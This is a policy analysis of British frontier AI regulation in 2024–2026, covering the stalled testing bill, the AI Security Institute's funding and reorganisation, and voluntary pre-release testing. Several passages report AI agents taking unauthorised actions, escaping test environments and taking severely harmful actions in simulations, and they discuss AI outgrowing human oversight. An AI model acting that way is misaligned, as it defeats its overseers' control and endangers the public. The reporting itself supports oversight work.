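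The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had originally hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024 and now did not expect it before the summer. The newspaper linked the delay to their wish to align with the Trump administration. The bill was not published that summer either.

In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety, which would not be ready until after the next King's Speech. Peers had spent the spring trying to amend a separate data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used in training. By promising a comprehensive bill, Kyle could tell them that the government would deal with copyright later.

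Ministers made the short safety bill harder to pass by tying it to the bitter dispute over copyright. Few people outside the frontier companies had a direct interest in whether AISI could test unreleased models. Copyright mattered to musicians, publishers and film-makers, and to every company that trained on their work, but the two sides wanted opposite things.

In July 2025 the government was still promising to legislate. On 8 July Feryal Clark, a junior minister in Kyle's department, answered an MP's question about compulsory testing before deployment by writing that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" to "deliver on our manifesto commitment". Sixteen weeks later Narayan answered a similar question by describing AISI's voluntary tests.

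Liz Kendall had since become technology secretary. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* described a series of commitments that had not yet led even to a consultation. In early December Kendall all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025), which credits the story to Tom Bristow of Politico. Ministers hoped to deal with harms from AI through the Online Safety Act instead, and were amending a crime bill to cover child sexual abuse material. Both measures concern what people see or make with AI, and neither would help AISI test a frontier model.

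### The King's Speech of May 2026

The King did not mention AI when he opened the next session of Parliament on 13 May 2026. *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) names 27 bills, one of them a draft. Lack of parliamentary time is a weak excuse, since ministers found room for a bill to remove peerages, and the background notes add another to let mayors charge a levy on overnight visitors.

*King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) called the absence of an AI bill conspicuous, given how often Labour had promised one. It also noted that Starmer was facing his "sternest political test yet". Two days before the speech, Starmer had tried to relaunch his government, conceding that "incremental change won't cut it", but he lost office in July.

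### The testing law that lapsed in 2026

The Guardian reported on 18 September 2026 that Starmer's ministers had tried again that year, exploring a law on pre-release testing, but that the plan had lapsed. The proposed law was close in substance to the 2024 bill, except that it did not cover copyright.

Burnham's government initially left the idea open. In early August, about two weeks after the change of prime minister, Narayan told Reuters that if regulation began to seem useful, "of course, we will look at it". He did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism", according to ITPro's *Reports*, and he called Britain's access to unreleased models "really, really unique".

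He spoke just after AISI had documented agents taking unauthorised actions in its cyber tests. The agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI found no real-world harm, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

Pressure for a law then increased. Breese reports that Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and said AI companies had failed to act responsibly. Reports also emerged of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. But Figueiredo reported that the government would not support Alex Sobel's superintelligence ban, and by the end of September Narayan had told the Labour conference that he saw no point in a bill for its own sake.

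### What the cyber security bill could reach

On 12 October ministers named the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as the law they might use. The Cabinet Office said the government would "explore strengthening" the bill and the rules around it to address loss of control and near misses.

When ministers announced new AI security plans, they committed only to considering changes to the law, and said they would work out the details with MPs, peers, technical experts and "the operators who would need to deliver them". *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) overstates this in its headline, but its summary refers more accurately to "tweaks to legislation".

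That last phrase suggests that the burden would fall on the operators of essential services, most of whom buy AI from someone else. Since ministers have not settled the details, the comparison below assumes that they adopt the ideas they have mentioned and keep the bill's present focus.

| Situation | The testing bill planned in 2024 | The cyber bill with the changes under discussion |
|---|---|---|
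| A developer refuses to let AISI test an unreleased model | The developer would have had to hand it over | No duty to hand it over |
| AISI finds a serious danger before release | AISI would know, but had no announced power to stop the release | No power to stop the release |
| An agent breaks into a British hospital's network | No help once the attack had begun | The hospital would have to report a serious attack and meet stricter security rules |
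| An agent nearly gets into a water company's controls | No duty to report | The water company might have to report it |
| An agent escapes from a laboratory abroad without reaching a British service | Probably outside the bill | Probably outside the bill |

The cyber bill would be better at showing the government what AI agents are doing to British services. Near misses are valuable for this, because a hospital that blocks an agent may have learned something another hospital needs. The bill would also work against attackers who use open-weight models without a developer's oversight.

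But reports from victims arrive late. A water company can describe what an agent did to its network, but it may not know which model the agent used or whether the model's developer had seen similar behaviour months before. Only the developer would know that, and the bill would not require it to tell anyone in Britain.

Ministers could try to save time by adding such a duty to a bill already before Parliament, but amendments have to be relevant to the bill they amend. A duty on data centres in Britain to report escaped agents might qualify. A general duty on American developers to submit models for testing would be much less likely to qualify, and would raise the objection about lost access that Jonathan Reynolds made in December.

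Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was not satisfied with separate measures of this kind. It wrote in November that Britain still had no "legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance", and asked ministers for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together.

### Copyright

Ministers and commentators have suggested several causes for the delay, which are easier to judge against the dates. If copyright was the main obstacle, the bill should have moved quickly before Kyle combined copyright with frontier AI safety in June 2025, and again whenever ministers separated the two.

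Starmer's ministers missed their Christmas 2024 and spring consultation dates for the frontier AI bill while they were dealing with copyright separately. In 2026 they returned to the idea of a law covering only testing, but that attempt also failed.

Copyright helps to explain the year in between. A comprehensive bill needed a settlement between AI companies and the creative industries, and ministers had none to offer. They published an update in March 2026 and later replied to a House of Lords committee on the subject, but the reply did "not significantly advance" their position, according to *Regulatory Outlook*, a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke. Copyright was still unresolved, so the bill could hardly have been ready for the King's Speech in May.

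The delay came from a choice ministers made, and Kyle could have avoided it by leaving testing in a separate bill. He may have thought the larger bill had a better chance, or found it a convenient way to postpone two difficult decisions.

### Growth

A government that put growth first would be expected to drop laws that burden business and introduce laws that relax its obligations. The 2026 King's Speech fits this expectation well, because it included the Regulating for Growth Bill but no frontier AI bill. The trade association techUK (2026) observed that Starmer had made growth the main means of national renewal.

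In the background notes, the UK government estimated that AI had added £11.8 billion to the economy in 2025. It also wrote that nearly a third of the leaders of British AI start-ups were considering moving abroad, and that they blamed complicated regulation and a shortage of capital.

Those start-ups had little to fear from the 2024 bill, however, because it was meant for the handful of companies with the most powerful models. A start-up building a scheduling tool on another company's model would have had nothing to hand over. Ministers also included the frontier law in their growth plan in January 2025, so they did not then think it conflicted with growth.

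Growth is therefore a good explanation of why the bill lost priority, but a less convincing reason to abandon a law that would have cost most British businesses nothing, unless ministers thought it would deter the few large American companies whose investment they wanted. That possibility is close to the argument about Washington.

### A changing technology

Frontier AI changed a great deal while the bill was delayed. In 2024 ministers were mainly thinking about large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. By the summer of 2026 the urgent cases involved agents that left their test environments, and a law on pre-release testing passed in 2024 might already have needed rewriting.

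Officials who find it hard to regulate something that keeps changing would normally publish a proposal, collect objections and publish a better one. Ministers did not publish even a first proposal. On 12 October 2026, the day of Narayan's speech at Imperial College, AISI was only beginning to publish its view of where technical standards needed to improve.

A duty to provide access would also go out of date more slowly than most AI rules, because AISI could change its tests as the technology changed. The pace of progress is therefore a fair reason to be careful about rules on acceptable risk or containment methods, but it does not explain why the government has not introduced this bill.

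### Changes of minister

New ministers often review what they inherit, so turnover should produce delays soon after each change. Two of the setbacks fit this pattern. Kendall all but ended the comprehensive bill within three months of replacing Kyle. The testing law that Starmer's ministers explored did not become a bill under Burnham, who also abolished the department that would naturally have handled it.

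But Kyle was technology secretary for fourteen months. He had campaigned for the law in opposition, knew the subject and had a large Commons majority behind him. The first missed dates and the decision to enlarge the bill came during his tenure. Narayan has also provided some continuity, since he answered questions on AI under Kendall and kept the subject under Burnham. His position has been fairly steady, with voluntary testing now and perhaps a law later.

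Turnover probably made it easier to drop the promise. Kendall and Burnham had not spent months telling audiences that a bill was coming, so they suffered less politically for not introducing one.

### Lobbying by AI companies

Companies that would have to hand over their most valuable products had an obvious motive to oppose the bill. If their opposition kept it from being introduced, ministers should have become more willing to legislate once the companies changed their minds.

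By late 2026 several leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were asking for rules, so Reynolds could no longer say that the whole industry opposed binding ones. Ministers still declined, and on 6 December Reynolds ruled out a legal duty to test, less than three weeks after Byrne's committee had proposed a regulator.

OpenAI and Anthropic's support for regulation counts against lobbying as an explanation for the refusal in 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2025, when companies may have taken a different view in private. A company can also support regulation in general while objecting to each particular bill. OpenAI and Anthropic do not speak for every developer. A company that publishes its models' weights has more to lose from pre-release testing, because it cannot recall and correct a model if testers find a fault after release.

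Companies may not have needed to lobby hard against the bill. Ministers already believed that AISI's work depended on developers' goodwill, and may have avoided offending them for fear of losing it.

### Washington

The timing fits deference to Washington better than the other explanations. Ministers had planned to publish the bill by Christmas 2024, but Trump won in November and the bill did not appear. At the time, the Guardian's sources linked the delay to his win. Almost two years later, Reynolds was still arguing that Britain could lose access to American models if it passed its own law.

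Some evidence counts against this view. Ministers repeated their promise in January 2025, a week before Trump's inauguration, and Clark repeated it in July, but no bill followed. Stronger evidence is that the government has been willing to confront American technology companies on other subjects. In his October speech, Narayan said he was proud to "stand up to the richest man in the world", an apparent reference to Elon Musk, and to have announced a social media ban for under-16s.

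Ministers may have been bolder about deepfakes than about testing because Britain had more to lose over testing. Social media companies want British users, so Parliament can threaten to cut off their access to those users. AISI, however, has to ask developers for access to unreleased models. The ministers' positions were therefore consistent, and a specific fear of losing that access explains them better than a general wish to please Trump.

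This does not explain the delay in the first four months. Joe Biden was president when Labour took office, his administration had its own AI safety institute, and Kyle had been describing the law since the previous November. Ministers could have introduced a short bill before the American election. They seem simply not to have finished it in time, and after that they had a new reason to wait every month.

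Burnham's plan for the G20 leaves open the possibility of introducing protections in Britain before the international talks end, according to Business Quarter. If ministers are holding back because they fear losing access, they should become much more willing to legislate once the United States has its own testing law, because American developers would then have less reason to punish Britain for asking for the same thing.

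## The institute's money, place in government and work since 2024

Labour kept funding AISI while the frontier AI bill stalled. The government's 2025 plan gave the institute less money for each of the next four years than it had in 2025. In October 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, the government added enough money to turn the cut into an increase. By then Burnham had abolished DSIT, the department AISI belonged to.

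### The plan for £60 million a year

In June 2025 Rachel Reeves set aside £2 billion to carry out the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Highways Magazine reports that this covers the financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that £240 million of the £2 billion was for AISI. The sovereign AI unit was to receive up to £500 million.

In October, DSIT (2025) published a table of its research budgets that listed AISI's funding by year. The last row below adds the funding announced a year later.

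| Period | AISI's budget | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | £66 million | |
| 2026/27 | £60 million | 9% below 2025/26 |
| 2027/28 | £60 million | 9% below 2025/26 |
| 2028/29 | £60 million | 9% below 2025/26 |
| 2029/30 | £60 million | 9% below 2025/26 |
| Four-year total from 2026/27 | £240 million | £24 million less than four years at £66 million |
| Added in October 2026 | £120 million | Raises the total by half, to £360 million |

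After the 9% cut in 2026/27, the budget stays at £60 million a year, which will buy less as prices rise. If inflation averaged 2%, the 2029/30 budget would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, a real cut of roughly 16%.

According to a footnote to the table, AISI's money is enough to "maintain current operations". Nine months earlier, ministers had accepted Clifford's recommendation to "continue to support and grow" the institute, but they were no longer planning to grow it. DSIT did not explain how AISI would maintain its operations on a smaller budget, though the 2025/26 figure may have included some one-off costs.

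DSIT expected its total research budget to grow faster than inflation, and seven of the nine organisations and programmes in the table were due to have more in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The two exceptions were AISI and Britain's contribution to European Union programmes, which was falling partly because a temporary guarantee scheme was ending. The budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Clifford chairs, would more than double, from £184 million to £400 million.

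These were spending plans, and DSIT warned that it might move money between programmes. They still show that ministers in 2025 were willing to fund AISI until the end of the decade, as Sunak's government had conditionally promised to do, but did not yet think it needed to be bigger.

A level budget was a poor fit for AISI's work. In May 2026 the institute published tests measuring the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete. Narayan told Parliament that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, or grown about fivefold a year, and that the newest models were well ahead of the trend. An agent that works for days generally takes longer to test than one that works for minutes, uses more computing power, and leaves more for researchers to read. AISI can automate some of this, but on £60 million a year it would probably have had to test fewer models or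 test them less thoroughly.

### The October 2026 Budget

On 24 October 2026, four days before presenting his first Budget, John Healey announced much of its AI spending. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes an additional £120 million for AISI to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards.

The Treasury announced the £120 million without saying which years it covers. If AISI spends it evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, its budget will be £100 million a year, about 50% more than in 2025/26. If the money also covers 2026/27, the budget will be £90 million a year, 36% more than in 2025/26. It would be lower if the money had to last beyond 2030. In either of the first two cases, the new money is five times what the 2025 plan had saved.

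AISI's extra money won't all go on deeper testing of frontier models, because the institute will also have other work to do. Burnham has promised that it will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

The rest of the package suggests why the government changed its mind. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the individual items and reached £621 million, a total the government had not given itself. Two-thirds of this was for four security programmes:

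- £165 million for biosecurity
- £120 million for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for the National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve the country's defences

The sovereign AI fund received another £60 million, half as much as AISI received. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the money for AI safety and British technology companies at more than £700 million, probably because Healey announced further measures on the day.

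In June 2025 AISI was a small item in a programme for growth. Sixteen months later it was the second-largest security item in a package that went mostly to security. The attacks and escaped agents of 2026 explain the increase better than the Treasury's reason, which was still economic. The Treasury said AI would bring growth only if infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand the threats, but the government had also wanted growth in 2025, when it planned to cut AISI's budget.

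### From DSIT to the Cabinet Office

AISI was a directorate within DSIT until July 2026. Ministers had promised in January 2025 to put it on a statutory footing, but they had not done so by then. Burnham could therefore move it without changing the law.

The Financial Times reported Burnham's plan to close DSIT before he took office. A Labour source told the newspaper that DSIT's work needed to be "mainstreamed" and that it had "not been firing on all cylinders". *Burnham's plan to scrap DSIT sparks tech industry revolt* (Ingham, 2026) describes the plan's unpopularity with the technology industry. Julian Harris of techUK and Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition called it "the wrong change at the wrong time" in a letter to Burnham. They named AISI among the projects that would lose momentum.

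Clifford wrote that closing DSIT "would be a big mistake" because a reorganisation would take up the time of the government's most senior science and technology officials when they were needed for the work itself. He did not defend the department's record. Atif Syed, the founder of a company called Wootzano, disagreed with Clifford and thought DSIT needed "a serious overhaul".

Burnham scrapped DSIT on his first day as prime minister, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*. On 22 July the government announced that the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments, would take over AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector. The Financial Times had expected DSIT's work to go to the business and culture departments.

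AISI did not become an arm's-length body, which is a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. The government's fact sheet on the changes used the phrase "at arm's length" only for the new OneGov Delivery Agency, which will manage services such as civil service pensions, recruitment and official cars. AISI and the agency are easy to confuse because both belong to the Cabinet Office's group of organisations. AISI's website adds to the uncertainty because it still described AISI as part of DSIT on 30 November, when de Zoete and Burnikell published their letter to Burnham there. DSIT had been abolished four months earlier.

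On 3 August, Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026) reported Chi Onwurah's fear that the departments inheriting DSIT's responsibilities "may lack capacity to give them the attention they need". Three days later, Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reported her complaint that ministers had not confirmed press reports about where DSIT's teams would go. This was less of a problem for AISI because the government had already announced its destination.

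These warnings had a precedent in DSIT's early history. Sunak created the department to show that science and technology were priorities, but the Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that it struggled at first to influence other parts of government. It also had trouble recruiting senior staff when it took over digital services. Such problems can take a year or more to appear, and by early December AISI had been in the Cabinet Office for little more than four months.

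So far the move seems to have brought AISI closer to power. Within about three months it had secured a large budget increase. Burnham is also setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. On 30 November he told MPs it was "credit to Rishi Sunak" that AISI existed and called the institute "a global asset", according to the transcript published by Byrne.

AISI now works alongside teams with other priorities. The Cabinet Office is responsible for getting civil servants to use AI. Burnham has also created an AI Taskforce, chaired by the former science minister Lord Vallance, to direct the government's AI strategy and "unlock the opportunities" (Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026)). The same officials could therefore hear from AISI that a model is dangerous and from the Taskforce that hospitals need it soon. AISI faced the same tension in DSIT,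 which ran the AI Opportunities Action Plan, but it now has a better chance of taking a disagreement to the prime minister.

A later prime minister with less interest in AI could move the institute again or close it just as easily. If AISI were established by law, a government would normally have to bring a bill to Parliament to abolish it and defend the decision there.

### Staff, leadership and research

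AISI had about two dozen researchers in early 2024 and now has more than 100 technical specialists. Its directors are Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI.

Leung gave up both full-time jobs because of personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government credits her with a leading role in setting up AISI and building its research programme. She still advises the institute, but she stepped down as a full-time technical leader less than a month before ministers announced the extra £120 million.

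Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider AISI "highly effective". They give several reasons:

- its evaluations of unreleased models have found dozens of vulnerabilities
- non-profit groups around the world have adopted the software it built for testing
- it has attracted skilled technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector

The number of vulnerabilities is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were or how many the developers would have found themselves. The spread of AISI's software is easier to judge, because groups adopted it voluntarily.

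Some of AISI's most useful work for ministers tracks the whole field rather than a single model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* collects findings from this work for readers outside government. One AISI study compared the cyber skills of open-weight models with those of the leading closed models. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

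A developer cannot enforce its safeguards on a model that an attacker has downloaded. If AISI finds a dangerous cyber skill in a new closed model, its figures suggest that hospitals and water companies may have only about six months to prepare before criminals can download a model with a similar skill. British defences have to improve in that time, however responsibly the closed model's developer acts.

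AISI has also published academic research, including large-scale experiments in *Science* on what makes conversational AI persuasive. That subject is closer to the harms to society in the institute's original remit than to weapons or hacking. The institute also funds outside researchers, including through the Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Grants let the institute draw on people who would not join the civil service, but they are often among the easiest things to cut when a budget is tight because they involve no permanent staff.

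### The letter of 29 November 2026

AISI's best-known work under Labour is a four-page letter that De Zoete and Burnikell sent to Burnham on 29 November 2026. The next day, Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

The directors' reasoning starts from the fact that AI companies are already using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this is speeding up development. If the process went far enough, AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that it was "highly uncertain" how far it would go.

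The main finding of the directors' letter was that AI could outgrow people's "ability to oversee and control" it if development continues as it is, and that serious harm might follow. The directors introduced this warning with the words "we believe, though remain highly uncertain". Their finding leaves room for companies and governments to change the course of development.

Burnham went further than the passages he read. A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributes to the letter a statement that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", but the transcript shows that this was Burnham's own comment, made between the two quotations. He also said that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He may be right, and he had spoken to Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend as well as to AISI. But AISI's stated view was more cautious than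 much of the coverage suggested.

The letter is still useful to a government despite the uncertainty. If ministers waited until AISI was sure that AI could escape control, they might have little time left to prevent it. A credible but uncertain warning is a good reason to fund testing and prepare emergency plans, because both would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be smaller. It is a weaker reason for measures with very large downsides, such as stopping development altogether, because the case for them depends heavily on how likely the danger is.

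Burnham told MPs that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. That gives some support to the idea that AI capabilities are improving faster than defences. It is not evidence of recursive self-improvement, since people can carry out such attacks with models that cannot improve themselves.

### The biosecurity lab and AISI's independence

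The largest item in the October package is an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats. The government is spending £100 million on it, and OpenAI and Anthropic will support it with up to £200 million of resources, on paper twice the state's contribution. This raises a question about how far the state can rely on AI companies and still judge them freely.

Both companies are giving services rather than cash. OpenAI will provide £100 million of computing and credits for using its models, along with access to relevant models for trusted users, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic will provide credits, access and technical support worth up to £100 million. Companies set the prices of their own models, so the help may cost them much less than £200 million, and its value to the lab will depend on how much of it the scientists use.

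AISI's £120 million is public money, not money from the companies, and the Treasury listed the institute separately from the lab. The lab will look for dangerous pathogens and has no announced role in deciding whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are safe.

Even so, the arrangement could put indirect pressure on AISI. Suppose the institute wanted to publish a finding that a new Anthropic model could help someone make a biological weapon, while the government was relying on Anthropic's models to watch for biological threats. Officials might worry about the relationship even if nobody at Anthropic threatened them. The government's reliance would also grow over time, as the lab's scientists built their software around particular models and made it harder to change supplier.

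Having two suppliers reduces this risk, as does the lab's separate partnership with Google DeepMind. The government could reduce it further by publishing the agreements, with a clause stating that the companies' support does not depend on AISI's findings.

AISI needs AI companies for early access to models, and it has expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind. Some of these ties are unavoidable, because the companies have the models and employ many of the people who understand them best.

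Those people also move between government and industry. In her letter of 4 September, published by the House of Commons, Onwurah called it "a clear conflict of interest" that Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA. ARIA funds research that often involves AI, and under the 2025 plan it was to receive £1.22 billion over four years, about five times as much as AISI. Onwurah asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having Clifford stay out of particular decisions. Clifford does not run AISI, but he advised the government to support and grow it, and it tests Anthropic's models.

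AISI also has to be independent of ministers, and its position in the Cabinet Office makes this harder to guarantee. On 30 November, the day he announced his principles for an international agreement, Burnham asked AISI to publish a letter that supported his case for one. The timing does not make the letter's finding wrong, but other governments may wonder whether they would have seen a letter that was less helpful to him.

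Some signs suggest that AISI speaks freely. After an agent in one of its tests took actions that nobody had intended, AISI stopped the related work, investigated and published the results. The November letter also strengthened the case for the testing law that ministers had declined to introduce. In both cases, though, ministers supported publication or are not known to have opposed it. An Act could require AISI to report its main findings to Parliament, including any that the prime minister would prefer to keep private.

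## Whether voluntary testing works, and whether a law would end it

Under Labour, voluntary testing has given AISI early access to many of the most capable models, and at least one developer has improved its safeguards as a result. It broke down in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released models that AISI had reportedly not been able to test. The most likely cause was pressure from the White House. That complicates Jonathan Reynolds's warning that Britain would lose its access if it passed a law.

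### How a test comes about

A test depends on a developer agreeing to give AISI a model. The developer chooses which version to send and when, and it can send much more than the public will ever see. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, describes what Anthropic was sharing with government researchers by September 2025. They received systems at several stages of development, configurations that were not for sale, and internal security information. They also worked with early safeguards, and with data from the classifiers that screen for dangerous material, while trying to get around them. Anthropic concluded in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that deeper access made this kind of testing more effective. (CAISI is the American counterpart of AISI.)

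The Seoul commitments set no minimum time for outside testing, but the United States has suggested one. On 2 June 2026 an executive order asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The period was reportedly cut from 90 days after companies lobbied against it. The length matters because developers need time to fix what testers find. If AISI reports a weak safeguard two days before a launch, the company must either postpone the launch or fix the fault while customers are already using the model.

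AISI gives its findings to the developer and suggests remedies. The developer then decides whether to strengthen the model's safeguards, delay its release or release it unchanged.

The public may not be told which models AISI has received for testing. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models AISI had, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He said AISI aimed to publish results where it could.

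Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a description of how to defeat a biology safeguard would help people who want to cause harm. Secrecy about which released models AISI had tested is harder to justify. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell when a developer has stopped cooperating. The public learned of the September case from the Financial Times.

MPs have also struggled to get answers. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), a letter of 7 September, Liam Byrne complained to Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, that his committee had asked to meet the institute in July, but AISI had not confirmed the request until that week and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. The committee questioned AISI in October.

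### The tests on record

AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, but the public record describes only a few of those tests in any detail.

In the autumn of 2024 the British and American institutes carried out their first joint exercise, testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI safety institutes first joint test results* reports that they ran "separate but complementary tests" of the model's biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release on 22 October. Only the American biology results were made public.

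The best evidence that tests change products comes from September 2025. According to MLex, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported security vulnerabilities that the two institutes had found, some before release and some in later testing. Ticong writes that Anthropic used such findings to change its defences. Narayan has told Parliament that AISI's work leads to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment". The companies' reports are stronger evidence than his general statement, because the companies were admitting that outsiders had found weaknesses in their products. But they were also advertising their willingness to be tested, and neither report shows what they would have found without help.

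AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was useful as a warning to the people who defend British networks, rather than as a way to find a simple fault for Anthropic to repair. Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a computer network, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). It finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. It also succeeded in almost three-quarters of attempts at other tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Defenders benefit from learning this before attackers have similar tools.

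| Model | Did AISI test it before release? | What is public | Known change to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Anthropic, October 2024) | Yes | Some results, but only American ones on biology | Unknown |
| OpenAI and Anthropic systems (reported September 2025) | Some before, some after | Security vulnerabilities | Anthropic changed its defences |
| Gemini 3 (Google DeepMind, 2025) | Yes, according to an MP's question | That AISI had early access | Unknown |
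| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | Yes, according to ministers | Cyber results | Unknown |
| Claude Fable (Anthropic, by June 2026) | Yes, according to a minister | That AISI had early access | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, tested July 2026) | The July tests came after release | Unauthorised actions by agents | Anthropic tightened its controls on testing |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Yes, according to the Cabinet Office | That AISI had early access | Unknown |
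| Two OpenAI tools (reported December 2026) | Unclear | They broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours | Unknown |

The Mythos and Fable entries are based on ministers' statements in two debates. In May 2026 a minister told the Commons that AISI had engaged with "all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over Mythos (Westminster Brief). In June another minister told the Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable before release (Westminster Brief). Constantin reported the result for the two OpenAI tools.

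Only one entry records a definite change to a product. Companies may have made other changes without publicising them, but there is much clearer evidence that AISI gets early access than of what that access achieves.

In August 2025, 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating its international pledges by publishing no details of safety testing when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March, TIME reported. Their open letter, published by PauseAI (2025), cited Google's voluntary promise at Seoul to disclose how outsiders such as governments were involved in testing. The complaint was about disclosure, so it does not show that Google skipped any tests.

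A month later Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups thought Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments by using "a novel way to release new models". The strength of a promise to test before release depends on what counts as a release, which companies can decide for themselves unless a law defines it.

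### The September 2026 case

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is for general use, and its safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos lets vetted users do some of that work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on its own tests, says the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The model also had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any Anthropic had released, and AISI exists largely to examine models with capabilities like these.

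Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before launch, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release, and comparable American organisations had received access. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

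The government avoided criticising the company. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with partners "including Anthropic", and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

METR, an independent evaluation group, did test how far Anthropic's new model, Fable, could automate AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that this risk was low. But AISI lost the chance to look for weaknesses that Anthropic could fix before launch. AISI could examine Fable afterwards, as any customer could, but the model's safeguards are designed to block some of the abilities that AISI measures.

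An independent check would have been valuable. Ticong reports that in one of Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that the simulation did not predict real-world behaviour.

Three weeks later the problem also affected OpenAI. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

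By 11 October the White House had reversed its ban. AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied for it privately, according to a Telegraph report summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, it was nearly six weeks. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

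The arrangement has since resumed. A Foreign Office minister wrote on 3 December that AISI still tests the most capable models before deployment and has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic (UK Parliament's *USA* (2026)).

### Company choice, American restriction or timing

The American request is enough to explain why the models launched on 22 September were withheld. Two rival companies withheld models at the same time, an American official defended the policy, and access resumed when the White House reversed it.

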